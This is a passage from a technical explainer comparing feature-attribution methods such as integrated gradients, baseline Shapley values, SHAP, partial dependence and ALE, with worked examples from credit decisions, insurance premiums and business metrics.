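| (x₁ + x₂)³, (0, 0) to (5, 1) | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

When all features start from zero, integrated gradients divide the change in a product of their powers in proportion to the exponents, while baseline Shapley values divide it equally. An equal split seems naive to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*) when a feature raised to the power of 100 is multiplied by a feature raised to the power of 1.

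The two methods are more closely related than they appear in the table. Sundararajan and Najmi split each feature's movement into m steps, treat every step as a separate feature, and apply the Shapley value to all of them. For x₁x₂², the share of x₁ is then (2m + 1)/(6m). This is ½ with one step, about 0.42 with two and 0.35 with ten, and as m grows it approaches ⅓, the share given by integrated gradients.

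### The axioms that separate them

With continuous features, infinitely many methods satisfy efficiency, dummy, symmetry and linearity, so Sundararajan and Najmi add further conditions.

Baseline Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity, but integrated gradients can violate it. This property requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's target value with everything else fixed does not reduce its contribution. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), moving the target from (1, 2) to (3, 2) reduces the integrated gradient of x₁ from 1 to 0, because x₂ is now the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to target. The same change raises the baseline Shapley value of x₁ from ½ to 1.

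Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which requires the contributions to be proportional to the features' values when the model uses only the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are a borrower's debts on two credit cards, in thousands of dollars, and the model is (x₁ + x₂)³. A borrower who owes $5,000 on the first card and $1,000 on the second gets contributions of 180 and 36, which is 36 per thousand dollars on each card. The baseline Shapley values amount to 34 per thousand dollars on the first card and 46 on the second, although the model treats a dollar of debt the same on both.

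It took several attempts to prove that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a given set of axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric features equally. But this condition applies only when the two features have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the target, so a path that bends in other cases can still satisfy it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also gives counterexamples to another step in the argument.

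Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give repaired versions. In one, integrated gradients is the only method for smooth (analytic) models that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is nowhere larger than another's between the two inputs, its contribution per unit of movement is not larger either. The baseline Shapley values for the two credit cards violate this condition, because the slopes are equal everywhere but the contributions per thousand dollars are 34 and 46.

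Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and suggest choosing the method whose axioms suit the application. Proportionality makes sense for two debts in the same currency, but much less sense for a debt and a credit history.

### Subtracting SHAP values

SHAP values explain the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) attributes to TreeSHAP, a popular tool for tree models, the version in which v(S) is the average output when the features in S take their values from the input and the others vary as they do in the data. Averaging the baseline Shapley values from every record in the data to the input gives the same result.

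The SHAP values at an input sum to its output minus the average output. If we subtract the values at a from those at b, the average cancels and the differences sum to f(b) − f(a). In the running example, with independent features, the SHAP value of x₁ is 2x₁ + 1.5x₁x₂ and that of x₂ is x₂ + 1.5x₁x₂:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values at a | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| SHAP values at b | 1 | −4 | −3 |
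| Difference | −2.5 | −6.5 | −9 |

Now let only x₂ change, from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The output falls from 6 to −2, so x₂ should get the whole −8. But the SHAP value of x₁ falls from 3.5 to 0.5, so x₁ gets −3 even though it did not change, and x₂ gets only −5.

The −3 comes from averaging over the data. At both inputs, the SHAP value of x₁ measures the effect of moving x₁ from its values in the population, which average 0, to 1. This effect is greater when x₂ is 1 than when it is −1, so the SHAP value of x₁ falls as x₂ falls. The calculation is correct, but moving x₁ from its population values to 1 is not part of the change from (1, 1) to (1, −1). If x₁ averaged 1 in the population, its share of the change would be zero.

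One advantage of SHAP differences is that they add up over successive changes. If a firm explains the change in a forecast every quarter, each feature's four quarterly SHAP differences sum to its difference for the year. Baseline Shapley values don't add up this way. They are +5 and 0 from a to (2, 1), and 0 and −14 from (2, 1) to b. These sum to +5 and −14, but the values for the direct change from a to b are +2 and −11.

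No method can both add up in this way and always give unchanged features zero. If one did, x₁ would have to get +5 when the change passes through (2, 1) and −1 when it passes through (1, −1), even though both routes have the same start and end.

Two kinds of SHAP value differ when features are correlated. The version above ignores the correlation when it fills in the missing features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version, which averages only over values that occur alongside the known ones. With a correlation of 0.5 in the running example, the first version still gives −2.5 and −6.5, while the conditional version gives +1 and −10, so the sign for x₁ depends on which version the software computes.

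Conditional SHAP values can also credit features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi fit a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and seven of the ten features had coefficients of zero. Those seven features still get nonzero conditional SHAP values, but their baseline Shapley values are zero. If no other patient in the data shares any of a patient's feature values, a conditional calculation that uses only exact matches gives all ten features the same SHAP value.

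To divide the change between two inputs, a and b, an analyst can give SHAP software a data set containing only a. In the version of SHAP that ignores correlation, the SHAP values at a are zero and those at b are exactly the baseline Shapley values.

### What an exact sum leaves open

Any smooth path from a to b gives contributions that add up to the total change. In the running example, suppose x₂ first falls from 1 to some value v, then x₁ changes from its value at a to its value at b, and then x₂ falls the rest of the way. The contribution of x₁ is 2 + 3v, which can be any number from −1 to +5, but the contributions always add up to −9.

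DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, passes differences from the baseline backwards layer by layer, and it also aims for contributions that sum to the change in the output. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different contributions for two networks whose outputs are identical at every input. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time. Suppose the output is x₁x₂x₃ and every feature goes from 0 to 1. The contributions are ¼, ¼ and ½ if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but ½, ¼ and ¼ if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first. Baseline Shapley values are ⅓ each for both networks, because they depend only on the outputs.

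The baseline is often a choice as well, such as when a lender explains a refusal. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on anything they cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could do differently.

An analyst can avoid splitting the interaction by reporting it separately, as +5 for x₁, −8 for x₂ and −6 for the two together. The reader can still halve the −6 to get +2 and −11, but those two numbers alone are not enough to recover it. With many features, an analyst could list the few largest interactions and split the rest equally, which keeps the sum exact.

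### Explaining a declined application

Nair and colleagues test baseline Shapley values on simulated credit card data with 50,000 customers and ten features. The model is a neural network whose estimate of risk cannot fall when, for example, an applicant has more overdue accounts. It declines anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 25 percent. The baseline is an acceptable record with an estimated default probability of 1.6 percent.

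One declined applicant has a probability of 29.4 percent and a gap in log-odds of 3.24. The length of the applicant's credit history contributes 1.93 to this gap, and credit inquiries in the past 12 months contribute 1.01. The three features that describe overdue accounts contribute exactly zero, because neither the applicant nor the baseline has any. A second applicant has a probability of 85.8 percent and a gap of 5.91. The three overdue features contribute 4.55 in total, and the length of the credit history contributes 1.57.

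The credit history ranks first among the model's features by permutation importance, even when related features are grouped. This matches the first applicant's main reason but not the second's.

Some of the ten features are strongly correlated, so switching them separately can create records unlike any real applicant. Nair and colleagues therefore also switch related features together, as five groups. For the second applicant, this lowers the contribution of overdue accounts slightly, to 4.48, and raises the credit history's from 1.57 to 1.79. The records and the model are the same in both calculations, but grouping changes the switching orders that the method averages over, so it can change the contribution even of a feature that stays on its own.

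Sudjianto and Burakov group features for a similar reason. Credit utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so switching one of the three alone would create a record that no applicant could have. They compare each declined applicant with 50 applicants who narrowly passed, and average the baseline Shapley values over the 50. With six groups, this takes at most 50 × 64 = 3,200 model runs. The averages sum exactly to the average gap, but Sudjianto and Burakov stress that this doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate comparison group. Even if the number for the revolving credit group is correct, the applicant can't tell from it whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit.

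### Explaining why a success rate fell

The same arithmetic applies when f is not a predictive model. In *Explaining the "Why"*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use it to explain changes in business statistics such as revenue or error rates. They treat each component of the statistic within each part of the business as a feature. They use the Shapley value for arbitrary statistics, including counts of distinct users. For differentiable statistics, they can instead use the Aumann-Shapley value, the method from economics on which integrated gradients are based.

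In their example, one data centre first handles 40 of 50 requests successfully and later 45 of 50. Another first handles 10 of 20 and later 55 of 100. Both success rates improve, but the overall rate falls from 71.4 to 66.7 percent because a much larger share of requests goes to the weaker centre.

If the features are the four counts, the Shapley contributions in percentage points are +5.2 for the first centre's successes, +47.1 for the second centre's successes and −57.1 for the second centre's requests. The first centre's requests did not change, so their contribution is zero. Summed by centre, the contributions are +5.2 and −10.0. The Aumann-Shapley value gives about +4.8 and −9.5 for the same two centres.

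The large numbers arise because the Shapley calculation includes impossible mixtures of old and new values. In one, the second centre has its new successes but its old number of requests, which makes the overall success rate 136 percent.

We can instead use each centre's success rate and the first centre's share of requests as the features. The contributions are then +5.2 for the first centre's better rate, +2.4 for the second centre's better rate and −12.4 for the shift in requests. The two methods now agree, because the overall rate is a sum of products. These contributions explain the fall much more clearly, although the data and the total are the same. The choice of features can therefore matter more than the choice between the two methods.

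### How often do explanations disagree in practice?

Disagreement of this kind is common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, and 84 percent said they encounter conflicting explanations in their daily work. Krishna and colleagues also measured how far explanation methods agree. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

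A low correlation does not show that any of the methods is wrong. In the running example, +2 and −2.5 are both correct results for x₁, but they answer different questions. A user who sees only one result may not know which question it answers. Sarpong and Commey recommend that every study report the baseline, the path and how its method fills in missing features.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This doesn't show which method suits the user's question, and a lender would still need a reason to prefer a model trained this way.

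Explanations can also disagree because the model has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the most important feature according to SHAP is unstable in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. According to the paper, this happens because a model retrained on correlated features can rely on a different one of them each time. SHAP still computes each model's Shapley values correctly. The main reason a lender gives an applicant could therefore change after a routine model update, even if the estimated risk hardly moves.

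### Can the contributions predict what happens next?

A more fundamental objection is that people can easily misread the contributions. A positive contribution from a feature that rose does not mean that raising it further would raise the output. In the running example, x₁ rises from 1 to 2 and contributes +2, but at b the model's slope in x₁ is −1, so raising x₁ further lowers the output.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this failure is general. Their theorem concerns a user who sees only a feature's contribution and wants to know how the output responds when that feature moves slightly around its target value. It covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions sum to the output minus the baseline output, or minus the average baseline output if there are many baselines. It is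 linear if each feature in an additive model gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Baseline Shapley values, integrated gradients and SHAP values are all complete and linear.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature is continuous around its target value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small interval that the user asks about. A single baseline record must therefore have a clearly different value of the feature.
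- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that interval with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, no test based on the contribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing at telling two local behaviours apart, because the contribution fixes the total change but does not constrain how the model behaves near the target. For example, consider two models of a single feature that goes from 0 to 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Completeness gives the feature a contribution of +1 in both models, but raising the feature slightly above 2 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

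This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also test neural networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They use each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simple slopes at the target sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

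The theorem is about small changes from b, so it does not show that the contributions are wrong as a division of f(b) − f(a). Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about such small changes by running the model directly. For ten features, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in a feature moves the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms. This estimate assumes that the output cannot change too steeply.

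They also note that more structure in the model can help, and Nair and colleagues' credit model has some. Its estimate of risk cannot fall as inquiries increase, so the applicant can be sure that fewer inquiries would not have raised it. This follows from how the model was built, not from the contribution of 1.01. To find out how much one fewer inquiry would have helped, the lender has to lower the number of inquiries in the application by one and run the model again.

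## How large is the mismatch on real data?

In tests on 13 real data sets, adding up partial dependence readings reproduced on average about 70 percent of the variance in a model's output. This implies that, for two inputs drawn at random, the estimated change in output is typically off by up to about 55 percent of the typical change. The error is much smaller for some models and much larger for others, so it's worth checking a model before using its curves to explain a change.

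### Rebuilding outputs from explanations

The 70 percent figure comes from Selbæk and Hammer, who tested how much of a model's output they could rebuild from an explanation alone. For each held-out input, they read off every feature's effect, added the effects to a constant, and compared the sum with the model's output. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no better than always guessing the average output, and a negative score means worse.

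The comparison covers partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs at altered copies of one input, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A feature's contribution is its coefficient in that linear model times the difference between its value in the original input and its average.

SHAP and LIME give numbers for individual inputs instead of curves. Selbæk and Hammer turn these numbers into curves by sorting the inputs into 20 groups by a feature's value and averaging the feature's contributions within each group. Without this averaging, SHAP would be certain to score 1, because the SHAP values at an input always sum to its output minus the average output. The averaged SHAP curves need not sum to this difference, because each curve depends on only one feature's value.

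For each data set, the study trains random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 20 random splits, holding out a quarter of the records each time. The table shows the average scores on real data:

| | Readings simply added | Curve values shuffled | Coefficients refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
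| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The second column tests whether the score depends on the explanation. Shuffling the values along each curve keeps their sizes but breaks their link to the feature, and every method then scores below zero. In the third column, Selbæk and Hammer multiply each curve by a coefficient chosen to fit the model's outputs.

SHAP scored higher than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 data sets, while the difference between partial dependence and ALE was too small to say which was better. Refitting cut SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the gap came from curves that were too steep or too shallow. LIME gained the most from refitting because its linear models shrink their coefficients, which makes its curves too flat.

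The averaging step might have given SHAP an unfair advantage. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer apply the same averaging to the model's own outputs, without using any explanation method. With refitted coefficients, this scores 0.781, which is below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence but above LIME.

Despite these losses, the summed curves predict the real outcome almost as well as the original models do, so a high predictive score does not show that they reproduce the models' outputs closely. On average, the models rank a random positive case above a random negative one with probability 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the summed SHAP curves and 0.890 for the summed partial dependence curves.

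Some popular measures of explanation quality would not reveal a bad explanation either. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked how often each measure rated the intact version better. Their own score did so in 97 percent of comparisons, and an established measure called faithfulness correlation did so in 98 percent. Another, called infidelity, rated the intact version better than the shuffled one only 35 percent of the time. Measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few features usually rated the damaged version better.

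### Stronger interactions and correlations

The nine synthetic designs show how interactions and correlations affect the curves. Five of them have independent features, with interactions supplying between 0 and 75 percent of the true function's variance. An additive summary can therefore reproduce all of the variance in the design without interactions, but at most about 25 percent in the design with the most. Refitting the partial dependence curves recovered none of this loss. It changed the scores by at most 0.4 percent for three model families and lowered them by 1.5 to 4.1 percent for random forests. SHAP scored slightly below partial dependence on all five designs, by 0.005 on average.

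When the features are correlated, refitting does help. Three designs keep the interaction setting fixed and raise the correlation between every pair of features. The table shows how much refitting raises the partial dependence score:

| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18% | 7.2% |
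| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59% | 38% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the unfitted curves still score 0.885 for boosted trees and 0.905 for random forests, but only 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not directly test, that smooth models can give extreme outputs when partial dependence evaluates them far from the data, while tree models cannot.

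They estimate that leaving the curves unfitted loses only 1 to 2 percent at the correlations typical of real data. The loss appears larger in their own results on real data, where refitting raised the average partial dependence score by about 15 percent, from 0.702 to 0.805.

On the real data, 48 percent of the results for the other methods beat the summed partial dependence curves. Correlation also explains this, because Selbæk and Hammer's theorem that no method can beat these curves applies only when features are independent.

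The running example shows how this can happen. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging the SHAP values at each value of a feature gives the same curves as ALE. The sum of these curves reproduces 72 percent of the output's variance, compared with 38 percent for partial dependence.

### From single inputs to changes

Selbæk and Hammer rebuild the output for one input at a time. They do not compare two inputs, so their scores are only indirect evidence about changes in the output.

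For two inputs drawn independently from the same population, the mean squared miss divided by the mean squared change is still at most 1 minus the score, as with the simplified models that *midr* fits. The average partial dependence score of 0.702 puts this limit at about 30 percent. Its square root puts the typical miss at no more than about 55 percent of the typical change. The same calculation gives limits of about 54 percent for ALE, 45 percent for SHAP curves and 68 percent for LIME.

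These figures do not apply to pairs chosen for their similarity, such as a declined applicant and the nearest accepted one. The scores also test only the sum, which can be accurate even if the individual contributions are wrong.

The choice of data sets matters too. Selbæk and Hammer removed one data set on which the partial dependence reconstruction of a support vector machine was so poor that it dominated the averages. They acknowledge that it was the clearest real case of the failure their theory predicts. They also left out data with mostly yes-or-no columns, including a credit data set, because the methods can't be distinguished on such columns. Lenders often have many of them.

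### Measuring interaction strength first

A simple check can show whether a model is a good candidate for summed curves. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, define interaction strength as

IAS = Σ (f(x) − summed ALE curves at x)² / Σ (f(x) − average output)²,

where both sums run over the records in the data and the summed curves include the average output as a constant. A value of 0 means that the curves reproduce every output exactly. A value of 1 means that they do no better than the average output.

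Molnar and colleagues compute the measure for several models on four data sets:

| | Bike rentals | Boston Housing | Superconductivity | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Support vector machine | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The abalone results show that interaction strength depends on the model as well as the data. The random forest and the support vector machine have the same prediction error there, but the forest's interaction strength is more than twice as high. Someone who plans to explain changes with curves has good reason to prefer the support vector machine.

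Accuracy sometimes requires interactions between features. In a search for models of white wine quality, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 points and an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with an interaction strength of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52.

Even a low interaction strength can mean noticeable misses, because the measure uses squares. The random forest for bike rentals has an interaction strength of only 0.06, but the square root is about 0.24, so for random pairs of records the typical miss could be up to 24 percent of the typical change. For the most accurate wine model, it could be up to 80 percent.

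The Python package scikit-explain computes the measure, and its *Feature Interactions* guide interprets low values as a sign that interactions are relatively minor. But the result is one number for the whole model. As *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) points out, it does not measure the interactions of individual features, so it can't show which features' readings are unreliable. Molnar and colleagues add that it does not separate interactions between pairs of features from those among larger groups.

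A lower interaction strength also doesn't guarantee a better answer for a given pair. In the running example, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the interaction strength from 0.64 to 0.28 but moves the ALE total for a and b further from the actual change.

### Age and transplants in health insurance

Even without curves, a ranking for the whole population can point to the wrong feature. Borgonovo and colleagues train a neural network on 986 medical insurance premiums, using ten features such as age, weight, chronic diseases and organ transplants. The network explains 80 percent of the variance in held-out premiums.

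Across the whole portfolio, age has the largest Shapley effect, which means it accounts for more of the variance in premiums than any other feature. Borgonovo and colleagues also compare pairs of real policyholders. At each age, they take the person with the lowest premium as the baseline and the person with the highest as the target, and use baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in premium among the features.

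Both people in a pair have the same age, so age contributes nothing. Above age 30, having had a transplant contributes most to the higher premium. Above 50, body weight comes second, while chronic disease matters more at younger ages. The portfolio ranking is irrelevant to a policyholder's question about why someone of the same age pays less.

Pairs of equal age are an extreme case because age, the top-ranked feature, cannot contribute to the difference. But the ranking also changes when age can contribute. Borgonovo and colleagues compare each policyholder with an artificial one who has the average value of every feature. Age lowers the premium for people under 30 and raises it for people over 50, although its Shapley effect for the whole portfolio is a single positive number. When they average the individual importances only over people aged 30 to 40, transplants replace age as the most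 important feature.

The results for pairs of features also differ. Being over 50 and having had at least two major surgeries has the largest joint effect on the difference from the average policyholder, and this effect raises the premium. In the analysis of variance, the joint value for age and surgeries is strongly negative because the two features carry much of the same information, not because the combination lowers the premium.

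### Income and location in California

Leaving out interactions can make an important feature look irrelevant. Fumagalli and colleagues measure each feature's share of the variance, both on its own (its main effect) and with all its interactions (its full effect), in a boosted-tree model of house prices in California districts. They find that median income has almost no main effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

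If two districts in the same place differ only in income, the whole difference in their predicted prices is due to income. Income's partial dependence curve would show almost none of that difference. The variance of a feature's partial dependence curve is its main-effect variance, which is small for income, so the curve would be nearly flat. Someone who saw only the first-order results might therefore conclude that income hardly matters to this model.

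The full effect warns the reader not to ignore income, but like a total Sobol index, it can't give income's contribution to that difference.

### How much depends on the other features?

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures this problem at individual inputs. A feature's standalone effect is its centred partial dependence value, and its in-context effect is the signed version of local permutation importance. The difference between the two comes from interactions. For x₁ at b in the running example, the standalone effect is +4 and the in-context effect is −2, so interactions account for −6 and reverse the sign.

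Across six data sets and six kinds of model, with ten inputs for each combination, interactions make up 42 to 79 percent of the explained effect. This measure probably overstates their net influence. Oh averages the standalone effects over the other records before taking absolute values, but takes the absolute value of each interaction before averaging, so positive and negative interactions cannot cancel.

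In a model of medical insurance charges, partial dependence gives every smoker the same value for smoking. For smokers with a body-mass index (weight relative to height) of 30 or more, interactions add $7,198 to that value on average. For smokers with a lower index, they subtract $8,804. The $7,198 average comes from only seven people, but the two groups clearly need different explanations.

Equal SHAP values can also hide such differences. Oh labels features by how they act, for example alone or amplified by other features. Among pairs of cases with nearly identical SHAP values, 45 to 57 percent had different labels, depending on the data set.

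### Global rankings against individual explanations

Global results are also a weak guide to particular cases in other recent comparisons. *FLEX* (2025) counts how often each feature changes when one alters an input to obtain a different prediction. Among experienced drivers in one data set, these frequencies have a correlation of only 0.35 with those for the whole data set, and in a second group the correlation is 0.50.

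*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP values for individual sentences with SHAP values averaged over many sentences. The features are patterns of activity inside a language model, and the test switches them off in 100 sentences. The individual values better predict the direction of the effects. They also seem to rank the features by importance better, but this advantage disappears when only features active in the sentence are compared. Averaging therefore loses information about direction, which a signed contribution has to include.

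Agreement between global rankings doesn't show how large the mismatch is either. On five data sets, Ferrere and colleagues compare the rankings from their decomposition with those from three SHAP-based methods. The average correlations are between 0.91 and 0.93, but they caution that this does not show that the individual attributions agree. For example, when the features are independent, averaging the absolute SHAP values gives identical rankings for the running example and its twin g, which has the opposite interaction. From a to b, however, the SHAP values change by −2.5 and −6.5 for the running example and by +6.5 and +2.5 for g.

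None of these studies adds up partial dependence or ALE readings for pairs of real inputs and compares the totals with the actual changes in the model's output. Once the curves exist, the comparison takes only two model runs per pair. A lender could make this comparison for several hundred declined applicants, each paired with the accepted record the lender would use in the explanation.
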